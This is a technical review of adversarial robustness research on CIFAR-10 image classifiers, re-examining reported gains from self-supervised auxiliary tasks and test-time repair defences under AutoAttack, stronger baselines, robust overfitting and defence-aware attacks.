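The auxiliary tasks improve five of the six results, but the attack is probably too weak to measure robustness. In 7 of the 21 CheXpert networks, AUC is higher under attack than on clean images. With rotation prediction, for example, the attack raises the AUC for atelectasis from 74.50% to 78.32%. The paper reports no AutoAttack results for these networks.

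## The gains re-measured with AutoAttack and stronger baselines

Chen and colleagues' average of three pretrained networks classified 54.64% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly under PGD-20, 7.4 points more than their baseline. Under AutoAttack its accuracy is 51.56%, only 2.3 points above that of an ordinary adversarially trained ResNet-50 from another source. The lead probably shrank more because of the stronger baseline than because of the stronger attack.

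### The three-network average on RobustBench

The AutoAttack score comes from RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, a public leaderboard that ranks published defences by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Its late-2020 edition lists the paper by Chen and colleagues with a note that the entry uses three models. The entry is almost certainly the average of the paper's Selfie, rotation and jigsaw networks, because its clean accuracy of 86.04% equals the paper's figure for that average.

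The same edition lists a ResNet-50 from Robustness, a public code library, trained with plain adversarial training and no extra data. All figures are accuracies in percent.

| Model | Clean | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues' baseline, one network | 84.72 | 47.22 | – |
| Chen and colleagues' average of three networks | 86.04 | 54.64 | 51.56 |
| Robustness library, one network | 87.03 | – | 49.25 |

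The library's network has higher robust accuracy under AutoAttack than Chen and colleagues' baseline has under PGD-20, an easier test. Its clean accuracy is also 2.3 points higher. The original baseline was therefore weak, by at least two points of robust accuracy and probably four or five.

The remaining 2.3 points may not come from self-supervision either. Chen and colleagues' best single network scored 51.05% under PGD-20. If AutoAttack lowers that score by 3.1 points, as it does for the average, the network would score about 48%, slightly less than the library's network without pretraining. This is a rough estimate, because the two ResNet-50s differ in details and AutoAttack may affect a single network differently from an average.

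### When the baseline drops too

A stronger attack finds more adversarial examples on almost every network, including the baseline. The gain therefore shrinks only if AutoAttack lowers the defence's accuracy more than the baseline's. The defence fell by 3.1 points, from 54.64% to 51.56%, but if the baseline fell by the same amount, the gain would be unchanged. Measuring the change in the gain requires the scores of both networks under both attacks.

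Fan and colleagues give all four scores for joint pretraining on Selfie, rotation prediction and jigsaw, which they compare with their own contrastive method, AdvCL, on a ResNet-18. They also test two other contrastive methods, RoCL and ACL, which attack randomly altered copies of an image and train the network to give the copies similar features. AdvCL attacks the unaltered image instead. It also uses a copy that keeps only the fine detail, and trains the network to predict which cluster of similar images each image belongs to.

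In the table, "full" means adversarial fine-tuning of the whole network. "Linear" means training a single linear classification layer on clean images while the rest of the network stays frozen. All figures are robust accuracies in percent.

| Pretraining | Full, PGD-20 | Full, AutoAttack | Linear, PGD-20 | Linear, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, adversarial | 49.89 | 46.19 | 44.40 | 42.22 |
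| Selfie, rotation and jigsaw | 51.52 | 48.13 | 18.22 | 16.07 |
| RoCL | 51.35 | 47.88 | 39.54 | 28.38 |
| ACL | 52.82 | 49.27 | 42.87 | 39.13 |
| AdvCL | 52.77 | 49.77 | 50.45 | 42.57 |

With full fine-tuning, AutoAttack lowers every score by a similar amount, 3.0 to 3.7 points, so the gains remain. Joint pretraining scores 1.6 points higher than supervised pretraining under PGD-20 and 1.9 points higher under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-100, it scores 1.0 point higher under PGD-20 and 0.9 points higher under AutoAttack.

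With linear fine-tuning, AdvCL's lead over supervised pretraining falls from 6.1 points under PGD-20 to 0.4 under AutoAttack, which is less than the sampling error. On CIFAR-100 it falls from 4.3 points to 0.3. RoCL loses 11 points on CIFAR-10, compared with 2 for the supervised network.

Fan and colleagues had checked for gradient masking by raising PGD's perturbation budget and number of steps, and AdvCL stayed ahead in every test. Running PGD for more steps evidently didn't find the adversarial examples that AutoAttack found. Full fine-tuning avoids the problem, possibly because all the networks then finish with the same adversarial training on class labels, which may leave them with similar loss surfaces whatever their starting weights.

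The triplet loss of Mao and colleagues falls between these two cases. It beat adversarial training by 5.9 points under PGD-20. RobustBench lists what appear to be the same two networks, judging by their clean accuracies, with AutoAttack accuracies of 47.41% for the triplet loss and 44.04% for adversarial training. The gain under AutoAttack is therefore 3.4 points, a little over 40% smaller than under PGD-20.

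### Contrastive pretraining against a better baseline

The supervised network of Fan and colleagues is also a weak baseline. Bui and colleagues adversarially trained a ResNet-18 without pretraining or a contrastive term, and it scored 48.81% under AutoAttack. That is 2.6 points higher than the supervised network, and also higher than joint pretraining or RoCL. ACL scores 0.5 points higher than this ResNet-18 and AdvCL 1.0 points higher, though the training recipes differ.

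AdvCL also has a small data advantage because its cluster labels come from a network pretrained on ImageNet. This probably matters little, since accuracy under PGD-20 with linear fine-tuning fell only from 50.45% to 50.10% when Fan and colleagues took the clusters from a network trained only on CIFAR-10.

Jiang and colleagues, who introduced ACL, found a larger gain. On a ResNet-18 fine-tuned with TRADES, ACL raised accuracy under PGD by 3.5 points, from 49.36% to 52.82%. On a Wide ResNet, the gain was only 1.3 points, from 55.46% to 56.72%.

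A larger network may have less to gain from pretraining, but the two baselines also differ. Jiang and colleagues ran the official TRADES code for the Wide ResNet baseline, whereas their own default fine-tuning lasts only 25 epochs. If the ResNet-18 baseline, which started from random weights, followed this default, it trained for 25 epochs in total, compared with 1,025 for the network with ACL pretraining. Part of the 3.5-point gain could then come from longer training.

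ACL helps far more when labels are scarce. With labels for only 500 CIFAR-10 images, it raised accuracy under PGD from 30.46% to 50.67%, almost the 51.09% it reached with 5,000 labels. A slightly weak baseline can't easily explain a gain of 20 points, although an AutoAttack result would make the comparison more convincing.

### Rotation and jigsaw heads under AutoAttack

RobustBench lists *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, a 2019 ICML paper by Hendrycks and others, at 54.92%. Its title is confusingly similar to that of the rotation-head paper, but the entry is for a different method. It uses extra training data and a wider network (a 28-10 Wide ResNet instead of a 40-2), so its score can't show how far the rotation head's 50.4% under PGD-20 would fall under AutoAttack.

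In their GAT experiments, Ghamizi and colleagues used AutoAttack to test networks with co-trained heads. Rotation prediction greatly reduced robust accuracy, and jigsaw produced a doubtful gain. But their baseline's robust accuracy was 27.01%, 22 points below the Robustness library's ResNet-50, so these results are weak evidence of what either head would add to a well-trained network.

Ghamizi and colleagues also combined self-supervised tasks with stronger methods, including one that adds unlabelled images to adversarial training. Their version of that method reached 21.98% robust accuracy under PGD-10, and adding GAT with rotation prediction raised this to 35.29%. But RobustBench measured 59.53% for the original method under AutoAttack, on a 28-10 Wide ResNet, so the rotation head improved a version that had lost most of the method's robustness.

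Their results with less training data are also hard to interpret. The rotation network reached 39.20% robust accuracy under PGD-10 with a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images, 47.75% with a quarter, 16.63% with half and 36.13% with all of them. Doubling the data from a quarter to half shouldn't reduce robust accuracy by about two thirds, so either the training was unstable or PGD missed many adversarial examples on some of these networks.

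### Early stopping as a rival explanation

Robust overfitting could produce an apparent gain even if every attack worked perfectly. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) tracked a Wide ResNet's robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test images through 200 epochs of ordinary adversarial training, with the learning rate cut tenfold at epochs 100 and 150. Robust accuracy peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut and fell to 48.6% by the end, although the network kept improving on attacked training images.

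The table compares the best epoch with the average of the last five epochs, in percent. The first three rows use an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, and the last row uses an ℓ2 budget of about 0.5.

| Training | Robust, best epoch | Robust, last epochs | Clean, best epoch | Clean, last epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, CIFAR-10 | 56.8 | 48.6 | 86.1 | 86.6 |
| TRADES, CIFAR-10 | 55.0 | 49.4 | 84.1 | 85.0 |
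| PGD, CIFAR-100 | 28.1 | 21.4 | 52.7 | 54.1 |
| PGD, CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 71.6 | 68.9 | 88.7 | 89.0 |

In every row, clean accuracy rises slightly while robust accuracy falls. Chen et al. and Kucer et al. both chose their networks by clean accuracy, which favours late epochs.

Early stopping keeps the weights from the best epoch instead. Using the test images to find that epoch is slightly unfair, but it hardly affects the result. When Rice and colleagues used 1,000 held-out training images to choose the epoch, a ResNet-18 reached 53.1%, compared with 53.3% at its best epoch on the test set.

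Early stopping alone removed the advantage of TRADES over ordinary adversarial training. With the same architecture and 20-step attack, ordinary adversarial training reached 57.7% robust accuracy at its best epoch, compared with the published 56.6% for TRADES. TRADES had in effect used early stopping too, because its public code ends training one epoch after the first cut in the learning rate.

This casts doubt on Hendrycks and colleagues' baseline, which TRADES beat by 6.6 points. If TRADES and ordinary adversarial training were also about equal at their best epochs in their setup, the ordinary baseline should have reached roughly 51% instead of 44.8%. That would be slightly more than the 50.4% they got with the rotation head. However, their network is much narrower than the one Rice and colleagues used and may overfit less.

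### How much of the gains overfitting could cover

The Wide ResNet trained by Rice and colleagues lost 8.2 points to overfitting. Hendrycks and colleagues gained 5.6 points with a rotation head, and Chen and colleagues gained 3.8 with their best single pretraining task. Overfitting could explain all of the 5.6-point gain if the baseline lost 68% as much as Rice's network did and the rotation network lost nothing. It could explain the 3.8-point gain if the baseline lost 47% as much and the pretrained network lost nothing.

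These are upper limits, because the networks with a self-supervised task probably overfitted too. Overfitting can explain only the difference between the number of points each network lost to it, so if both lost five points, it would explain none of the gain.

When Jiang and colleagues chose every network by its robust accuracy on validation images, Selfie gained only half a point, but ACL still gained 3.5 points. Overfitting is therefore a poor explanation for ACL's gain.

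Rice and colleagues also tested whether other regularizers improve on early stopping. Using a ResNet-18, they tried several strengths of ℓ1 and ℓ2 penalties, which discourage large weights; cutout, which hides a square of each training image; and mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels. They also tried adding 500,000 images with guessed labels. Robust accuracies are in percent.

| Regularizer | Best epoch | Last epochs |
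|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3 | – |
| ℓ1 penalty | 51.4 | 47.0 |
| ℓ2 penalty | 53.6 | 44.8 |
| Cutout | 53.3 | 51.2 |
| Mixup | 53.7 | 50.9 |
| Extra images | 59.8 | 52.9 |

A gain measured at the end of training can disappear when each method is stopped at its best epoch. Cutout beats the ℓ2 penalty by 6.4 points in the last epochs but does slightly worse at the best epoch. None of the methods without extra images improves on the best unregularized epoch by more than 0.4 points.

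Rice and colleagues didn't include a self-supervised task, but the same comparison would show whether a rotation head does more than delay overfitting. The table gives some reason for pessimism about regularizers in general, because the one clear success came from adding more images, which a rotation task doesn't do.

### Training settings that move the baseline

The learning rate alone can change robust accuracy by as much as many of the reported gains. In the ResNet-18 experiments of Rice and colleagues, raising the starting rate from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered the best robust accuracy from 53.3% to 49.0%. Using a rate of 0.006 instead of 0.01 after the first cut raised it from 53.3% to 54.0%. This small change added 0.7 points, close to the 0.9-point gain that Kucer and colleagues found for the joint attack.

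The shape of the learning-rate schedule also matters. Rice and colleagues tried several schedules that lower the rate more gradually, including the cosine schedule that Hendrycks and colleagues used. All of them gave a lower best robust accuracy than the schedule with sudden cuts, and most still overfitted.

Giving the baseline and the new method the same settings helps make the comparison fair but does not guarantee it. A second loss changes the size and direction of the gradients, so the learning rate that suits a network with a rotation head may not suit one without it. Tuning each network separately, with the same number of attempts, would be fairer.

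Papers also run PGD with different settings under the same name. Rice and colleagues found that their PGD attack lowered the accuracy of their early-stopped network from 57.7% to 56.8%. Jiang and colleagues measured about a point less for TRADES than its published score because their attack started from random points. A one-point difference in robust accuracy between two papers may therefore reflect only how each group ran PGD.

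AutoAttack's fixed settings remove this source of variation, but baselines still differ widely. RobustBench lists the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues at 44.04% robust accuracy and that of Rice and colleagues at 53.42%. Both use ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10 without extra data. The newer network is twice as wide and uses early stopping, and the resulting 9.4-point gain is larger than the three-network average's 7.4-point gain over its baseline. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, a study of training settings, reaches 54.39% with the same architecture as the newer network.

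### Generated images and larger networks

The leading methods have since moved further ahead by using much more training data. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) adds images from a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture by removing the noise step by step.

These extra images also largely eliminate robust overfitting. Without them, robust accuracy on the validation images peaked at epochs 86 and 88 of 400 in two training runs. With 20 million generated images, the network was best at the end of training, so stopping early brought little benefit. Training too briefly became the greater risk, because the network hadn't learned enough from the additional images.

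*Initial Query*, a page on security researcher Nicholas Carlini's website, has a copy of the RobustBench ranking from about early 2024. A modified Wide ResNet ranked first with 71.07% accuracy under AutoAttack, followed by a network from the diffusion paper with 70.69%. Both have 70 layers and used 50 million generated images. The third entry combines two networks and scored 69.71%. Newer methods have probably raised the record.

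The best network without extra data in the 2020 edition scored 57.14%. RobustBench allows generated images in this category, where the record rose by almost 14 points in a little over three years. The titles and notes of the top three entries in 2024 mention network design, generated images and mixing classifiers, but no self-supervised auxiliary task.

Among recent work on self-supervised losses, the 2025 WSCAT experiments come closest to a careful test, though only for scarce labels. They use early stopping for every method and evaluate each one with AutoAttack.

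Testing a rotation head on networks trained on millions of generated images would be useful. If the head works mainly by slowing robust overfitting, it should add almost nothing there. If it makes the features depend more on shape, some of its gain should remain under AutoAttack.

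## Self-supervised losses used to repair inputs at test time

Unlike the methods described so far, three proposals from 2021 and 2022 use a self-supervised loss at test time as well as in training, to repair each image before classifying it. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) re-tested two of them with attacks that account for the repair. The robust accuracy of one fell from 51% to 3.7%, and the other did no better than the same network without repair.

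### The attack update with its sign reversed

PGD changes an image to raise the classification loss. The repair changes it to lower a self-supervised loss:

$$\text{attack:}\quad x^{t+1}=\Pi_{\varepsilon}\big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L_{\text{class}}(x^{t},y)\big)$$

$$\text{repair:}\quad x^{t+1}=\Pi_{\varepsilon_r}\big(x^{t}-\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L_{\text{self}}(x^{t})\big)$$

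The repair can't use the classification loss, which requires the correct label y. The repair budget ε_r limits how far the repaired image can be from the image the defender receives, because the defender doesn't have the original.

Suppose an attack has raised a pixel value from 120 to 128, and the repair can change it by up to 8, in steps of 4. If the gradient of the self-supervised loss is positive at this pixel, two steps return the value to 120. If the gradient is negative, two steps move it to 136, twice as far from the original as the attack left it.

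### Why an attack raises a loss it doesn't target

An attack changes the predicted class by shifting features that the classifier shares with the self-supervised head. The self-supervised head learned from the features of ordinary images, so it tends to do worse on the shifted ones. Mao, Chiquier and colleagues (2021) found in *Adversarial Attacks are Reversible with Natural Supervision* that attacks on the classifier also increased a contrastive loss.

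A low self-supervised loss doesn't guarantee the correct class. An image of an upright dog can have as low a rotation loss as an image of an upright cat, so repairing an attacked cat image could make it look more like a dog to the classifier. The method relies on the nearest ordinary-looking image belonging to the original class. This is plausible after a small perturbation, but an attacker can look for perturbations where it fails.

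Mao and colleagues also offer a proof that repair raises an upper bound on accuracy, because the correct self-supervised labels carry extra information about the class. This argument is unconvincing because their labels only record which altered copies come from the same image, which the defender knows regardless of what the image shows. The defender also computes the repaired image from the attacked one, so the repair can't add information about the class. At best it makes the remaining information easier for the classifier to use.

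### SOAP

*Online Adversarial Purification based on Self-Supervised Learning* (Shi, Holtz and Mishne, 2021) introduces SOAP, a method that trains a network jointly on classification and a self-supervised task, using noisy images instead of adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10, the self-supervised task is either rotation prediction or label consistency, which penalizes differences between the logits for two altered copies of an image.

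The repair takes five steps of size 4/255. Since the defender doesn't know the attacker's budget, SOAP tries several repair budgets for each image and keeps the smallest one that minimizes the self-supervised loss. The table gives accuracies in percent, with PGD-20 at 8/255.

| Network and task | Clean | Clean, repaired | PGD-20 | PGD-20, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, rotation | 73.64 | 71.97 | 0.47 | 38.53 |
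| ResNet-18, label consistency | 86.36 | 84.07 | 0.15 | 51.42 |
| Wide ResNet, rotation | 88.68 | 90.94 | 8.52 | 51.90 |
| Wide ResNet, label consistency | 93.40 | 91.89 | 3.55 | 53.58 |

These networks have little or no robustness without repair, so adding a self-supervised loss to training cannot replace adversarial training. When inputs are repaired, label consistency appears to beat the adversarially trained ResNet-18 in the same comparison, which reached 42.11%. That baseline is weak, since Rice and colleagues reached 53.3% with a ResNet-18 and early stopping.

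On both ResNet-18 networks, single-step FGSM lowers the repaired accuracy slightly more than PGD-20 does, to 35.80% with rotations and 51.02% with label consistency. This is a warning sign, because a twenty-step attack should do at least as well as a single-step one. Both attacks target the network without its repair step, so the stronger attack on that network isn't necessarily stronger against the full defence.

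### Contrastive repair of robust networks

Mao and colleagues start from adversarially trained networks. They leave the classifier unchanged and train a small contrastive head on its features, using clean images. At test time, they make four altered copies of each image and adjust the image over 40 steps to lower the contrastive loss. The repair can change each pixel by up to 16/255, twice the attacker's limit.

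The table shows robust accuracies in percent for three of their six CIFAR-10 networks.

| Network | PGD-50 | PGD-50, repaired | AutoAttack | AutoAttack, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, early stopping | 52.40 | 54.59 | 48.95 | 58.20 |
| Wide ResNet, TRADES | 55.05 | 57.00 | 53.16 | 60.67 |
| Wide ResNet, extra unlabelled images | 62.30 | 64.64 | 60.22 | 67.79 |

Repairing the inputs seems to raise accuracy by about two points under PGD and seven to nine under AutoAttack. With repaired inputs, the networks do better under AutoAttack than under PGD, although AutoAttack is the stronger test.

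Croce and colleagues trace this to AutoAttack's default output, which is the original image if the attack finds no adversarial example or the network already misclassifies the image. For the third network, AutoAttack found no adversarial example for 60% of the images, and the network misclassifies about 10% without an attack, so roughly 70% of the images that reached the repair step were clean. When they instead kept the strongest perturbation for every image, accuracy in their replication fell from 67.0% to 63.9%.

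### Combining several tasks

In *Using Multiple Self-Supervised Tasks Improves Model Robustness*, Lawhon, Mao and Yang (2022) argue that repairing an image with one task overfits the image to that task and lowers clean accuracy. They combine the contrastive loss with rotation prediction and inpainting, which fills in a missing centre of the image. Each step uses the contrastive gradient and the gradient from one of the other two tasks, which alternate, so it computes two gradients instead of one. All figures are accuracies in percent on one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network.

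| Repair | Clean | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.7 | 63.9 |
| Contrastive loss only | 86.6 | 65.3 |
| Three tasks | 87.7 | 65.6 |

The three tasks recover 1.1 points of clean accuracy. The extra 0.3 points under attack are within the standard error, which Lawhon and colleagues put at up to 0.4 points.

A defender can't tell which images are adversarial, so the repair has to run on all of them. Even if we take these results at face value, contrastive repair raises accuracy by 1.4 points on attacked images and lowers it by 3.1 on clean ones, so it improves overall accuracy only if more than 69% of incoming images are adversarial. With three tasks, the threshold is 54%.

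The choice of attack also affects accuracy more than the repair does. The network here appears to be the same one that used extra unlabelled images in the previous table. Its accuracy without repair is 63.9% here, 62.30% in Mao and colleagues' experiments, and 59.4% under the attack that Croce and colleagues used.

### Attackers who account for the repair

Shi and colleagues and Mao and colleagues both considered an attacker who knows about the repair. Their attack maximizes

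$$L_{\text{class}}(x',y)-\lambda\,L_{\text{self}}(x')$$

An attack that accounts for the repair searches for an image that fools the classifier but already has a low self-supervised loss, which leaves the repair little to change. The attack gives the self-supervised loss a weight λ. On the network trained with extra unlabelled images, contrastive repair raises accuracy from 62.30% to 64.64% at λ = 0. At λ = 4 the benefit disappears, with accuracy at 70.60% without repair and 70.55% with it, but both figures are higher than at λ = 0, so the attack is weaker overall. Mao and colleagues call this a "lose-lose situation" for the attacker, who should therefore ignore the repair. For SOAP with label consistency, accuracy also rose as the attack gave more weight to the self-supervised loss.

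These results only show that one way of accounting for the repair works badly. The formula evaluates both losses on the image before repair, but the attacker needs an image that the network misclassifies after repair. Such an image can have a high self-supervised loss, as long as lowering that loss doesn't make the network classify it correctly.

Mao and colleagues considered optimizing attacks directly against the repair, but expected unstable gradients to make this inefficient. An attack that failed for that reason would indicate gradient masking rather than robustness.

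### What remained after the re-evaluation

Croce and colleagues tested nine defences that optimize something at test time, attacking the classifier and its repair step as one system. Four appear below, including AID-purifier, which is guided by a detector of attacked images, and ADP, which uses a denoising network. Accuracies are in percent on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and inference time is relative to the network without repair.

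| Defence | Reported | Re-measured | Without repair | Inference time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOAP, label consistency | 51.02 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 518× |
| Contrastive repair | 63.83 | 58.4 | 59.4 | 407× |
| AID-purifier | 52.65 | 43.8 | 49.3 | 40× |
| ADP | 69.71 | 33.7 | 0.0 | 176× |

SOAP keeps 3.7 of the 51 points it appeared to gain. ADP keeps more of its gain, but ordinary adversarial training gives higher robust accuracy and doesn't slow inference. None of the five defences built on an already robust network improved on that network.

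Croce and colleagues conclude that contrastive repair weakens the classifier. The difference is only one point, so it may be safer to say that the repair adds no measurable robustness. They also had to use batches of 50 images instead of 512, which could hurt the defence because it compares each image with others in its batch. But against attacks that ignored the repair, accuracy with the smaller batches was almost the same as in the original paper.

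The released code for contrastive repair takes its comparison images from the attacked batch, so the attacker could alter those too. Croce and colleagues therefore wrote a version with separate comparison images hidden from the attacker. In that version, the repair didn't improve robustness even against attacks not designed to counter it, so the original gain may have depended on comparing attacked images with one another.

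The re-evaluation doesn't include the three-task method. Lawhon and colleagues, one of whom was first author on the contrastive method's paper, write that a defence-aware attacker can do no better than standard PGD. They base this claim on the earlier attack set-up and don't discuss the re-evaluation. Their 65.6% therefore has no independent support, and the result for contrastive repair on apparently the same network gives reason to doubt it.

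As for the authors of the nine tested defences, Croce and colleagues thank them for answering questions about their methods.

### Diffusion models in place of an auxiliary head

Some later methods use a diffusion model to guide the repair. *TARO* (Wesego and Rooshenas, 2026) adds noise to the image at two or three strengths and removes it with the model. Removing strong noise suppresses the perturbation but can lose details that identify the object, while removing weak noise keeps those details but may leave part of the perturbation. TARO combines the results into a target image and moves the input towards it over several steps.

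The classifier has no adversarial training, and without repair it scores 0% under attack. With the two-strength version of TARO, it reached 88.27% under a PGD attack that only approximates the gradient through the repair process, and 71.09% under a version of AutoAttack that follows the full process. The second test used only 128 images, so its standard error is about four points, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the 17-point difference.

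A variant that also uses a model of adversarial perturbations, trained on adversarial examples, reached 87.50% in the 128-image test, about 16 points above the 71.07% at the top of the early-2024 RobustBench ranking. However, Wesego and Rooshenas ran this evaluation themselves, and they warn that a repair can appear much more robust than it is when attacks don't properly follow the optimization inside it. An independent test on more images would be needed to confirm the gain.

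Researchers have also applied the idea to models that process images and text together. *FPT-Noise* (2025), for example, describes a related defence as a "counterattack" that adds noise to an image at test time to restore the correct answer.

### The cost of repairing every image

SOAP's repair takes five steps for each of eleven budgets and processes two copies of the image at every step, which adds up to 110 forward and backward passes before the final classification. Inference takes 518 times as long as normal, so a system that could otherwise classify 1,000 images per second would classify about two.

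Shi and colleagues present SOAP as an alternative to adversarial training that needs less computation, and they call the extra test-time computation "practically negligible per sample". Ten-step adversarial training needs about nine more passes per image than SOAP's training with label consistency, which adds up to 45 million passes over 100 epochs on 50,000 images. SOAP's extra test-time passes would cancel that saving after about 400,000 images.

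Mao and colleagues suggest stopping the repair early to save time, since a few steps gave much of the gain in their tests. But those tests used attacks designed without taking the repair into account.

Slow repairs also take a long time to test. According to *Fighting Fire with Fire (F3)* (2025), a repair with the diffusion method DiffPure takes about 50 times as long as a normal forward pass. A full AutoAttack evaluation for randomized defences can need 4,000 forward and backward passes per image, and running it on one model for images and text would have taken 25 hours on an H800 GPU. The researchers therefore used 20 attack steps instead of 100 and averaged over 10 random draws instead of 20, which cut the number of passes by about 90%. A slow defence can thus look more robust partly because researchers have to test it with a weaker attack.

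Croce and colleagues suggest that the extra computation needed for repair could become an advantage if it burdened the attacker even more than the defender. This is often the case for a single image, because an attack on the full system has to run the repair many times. But the defender has to repair every image that arrives, while the attacker only has to run the repair on the images they choose to attack.
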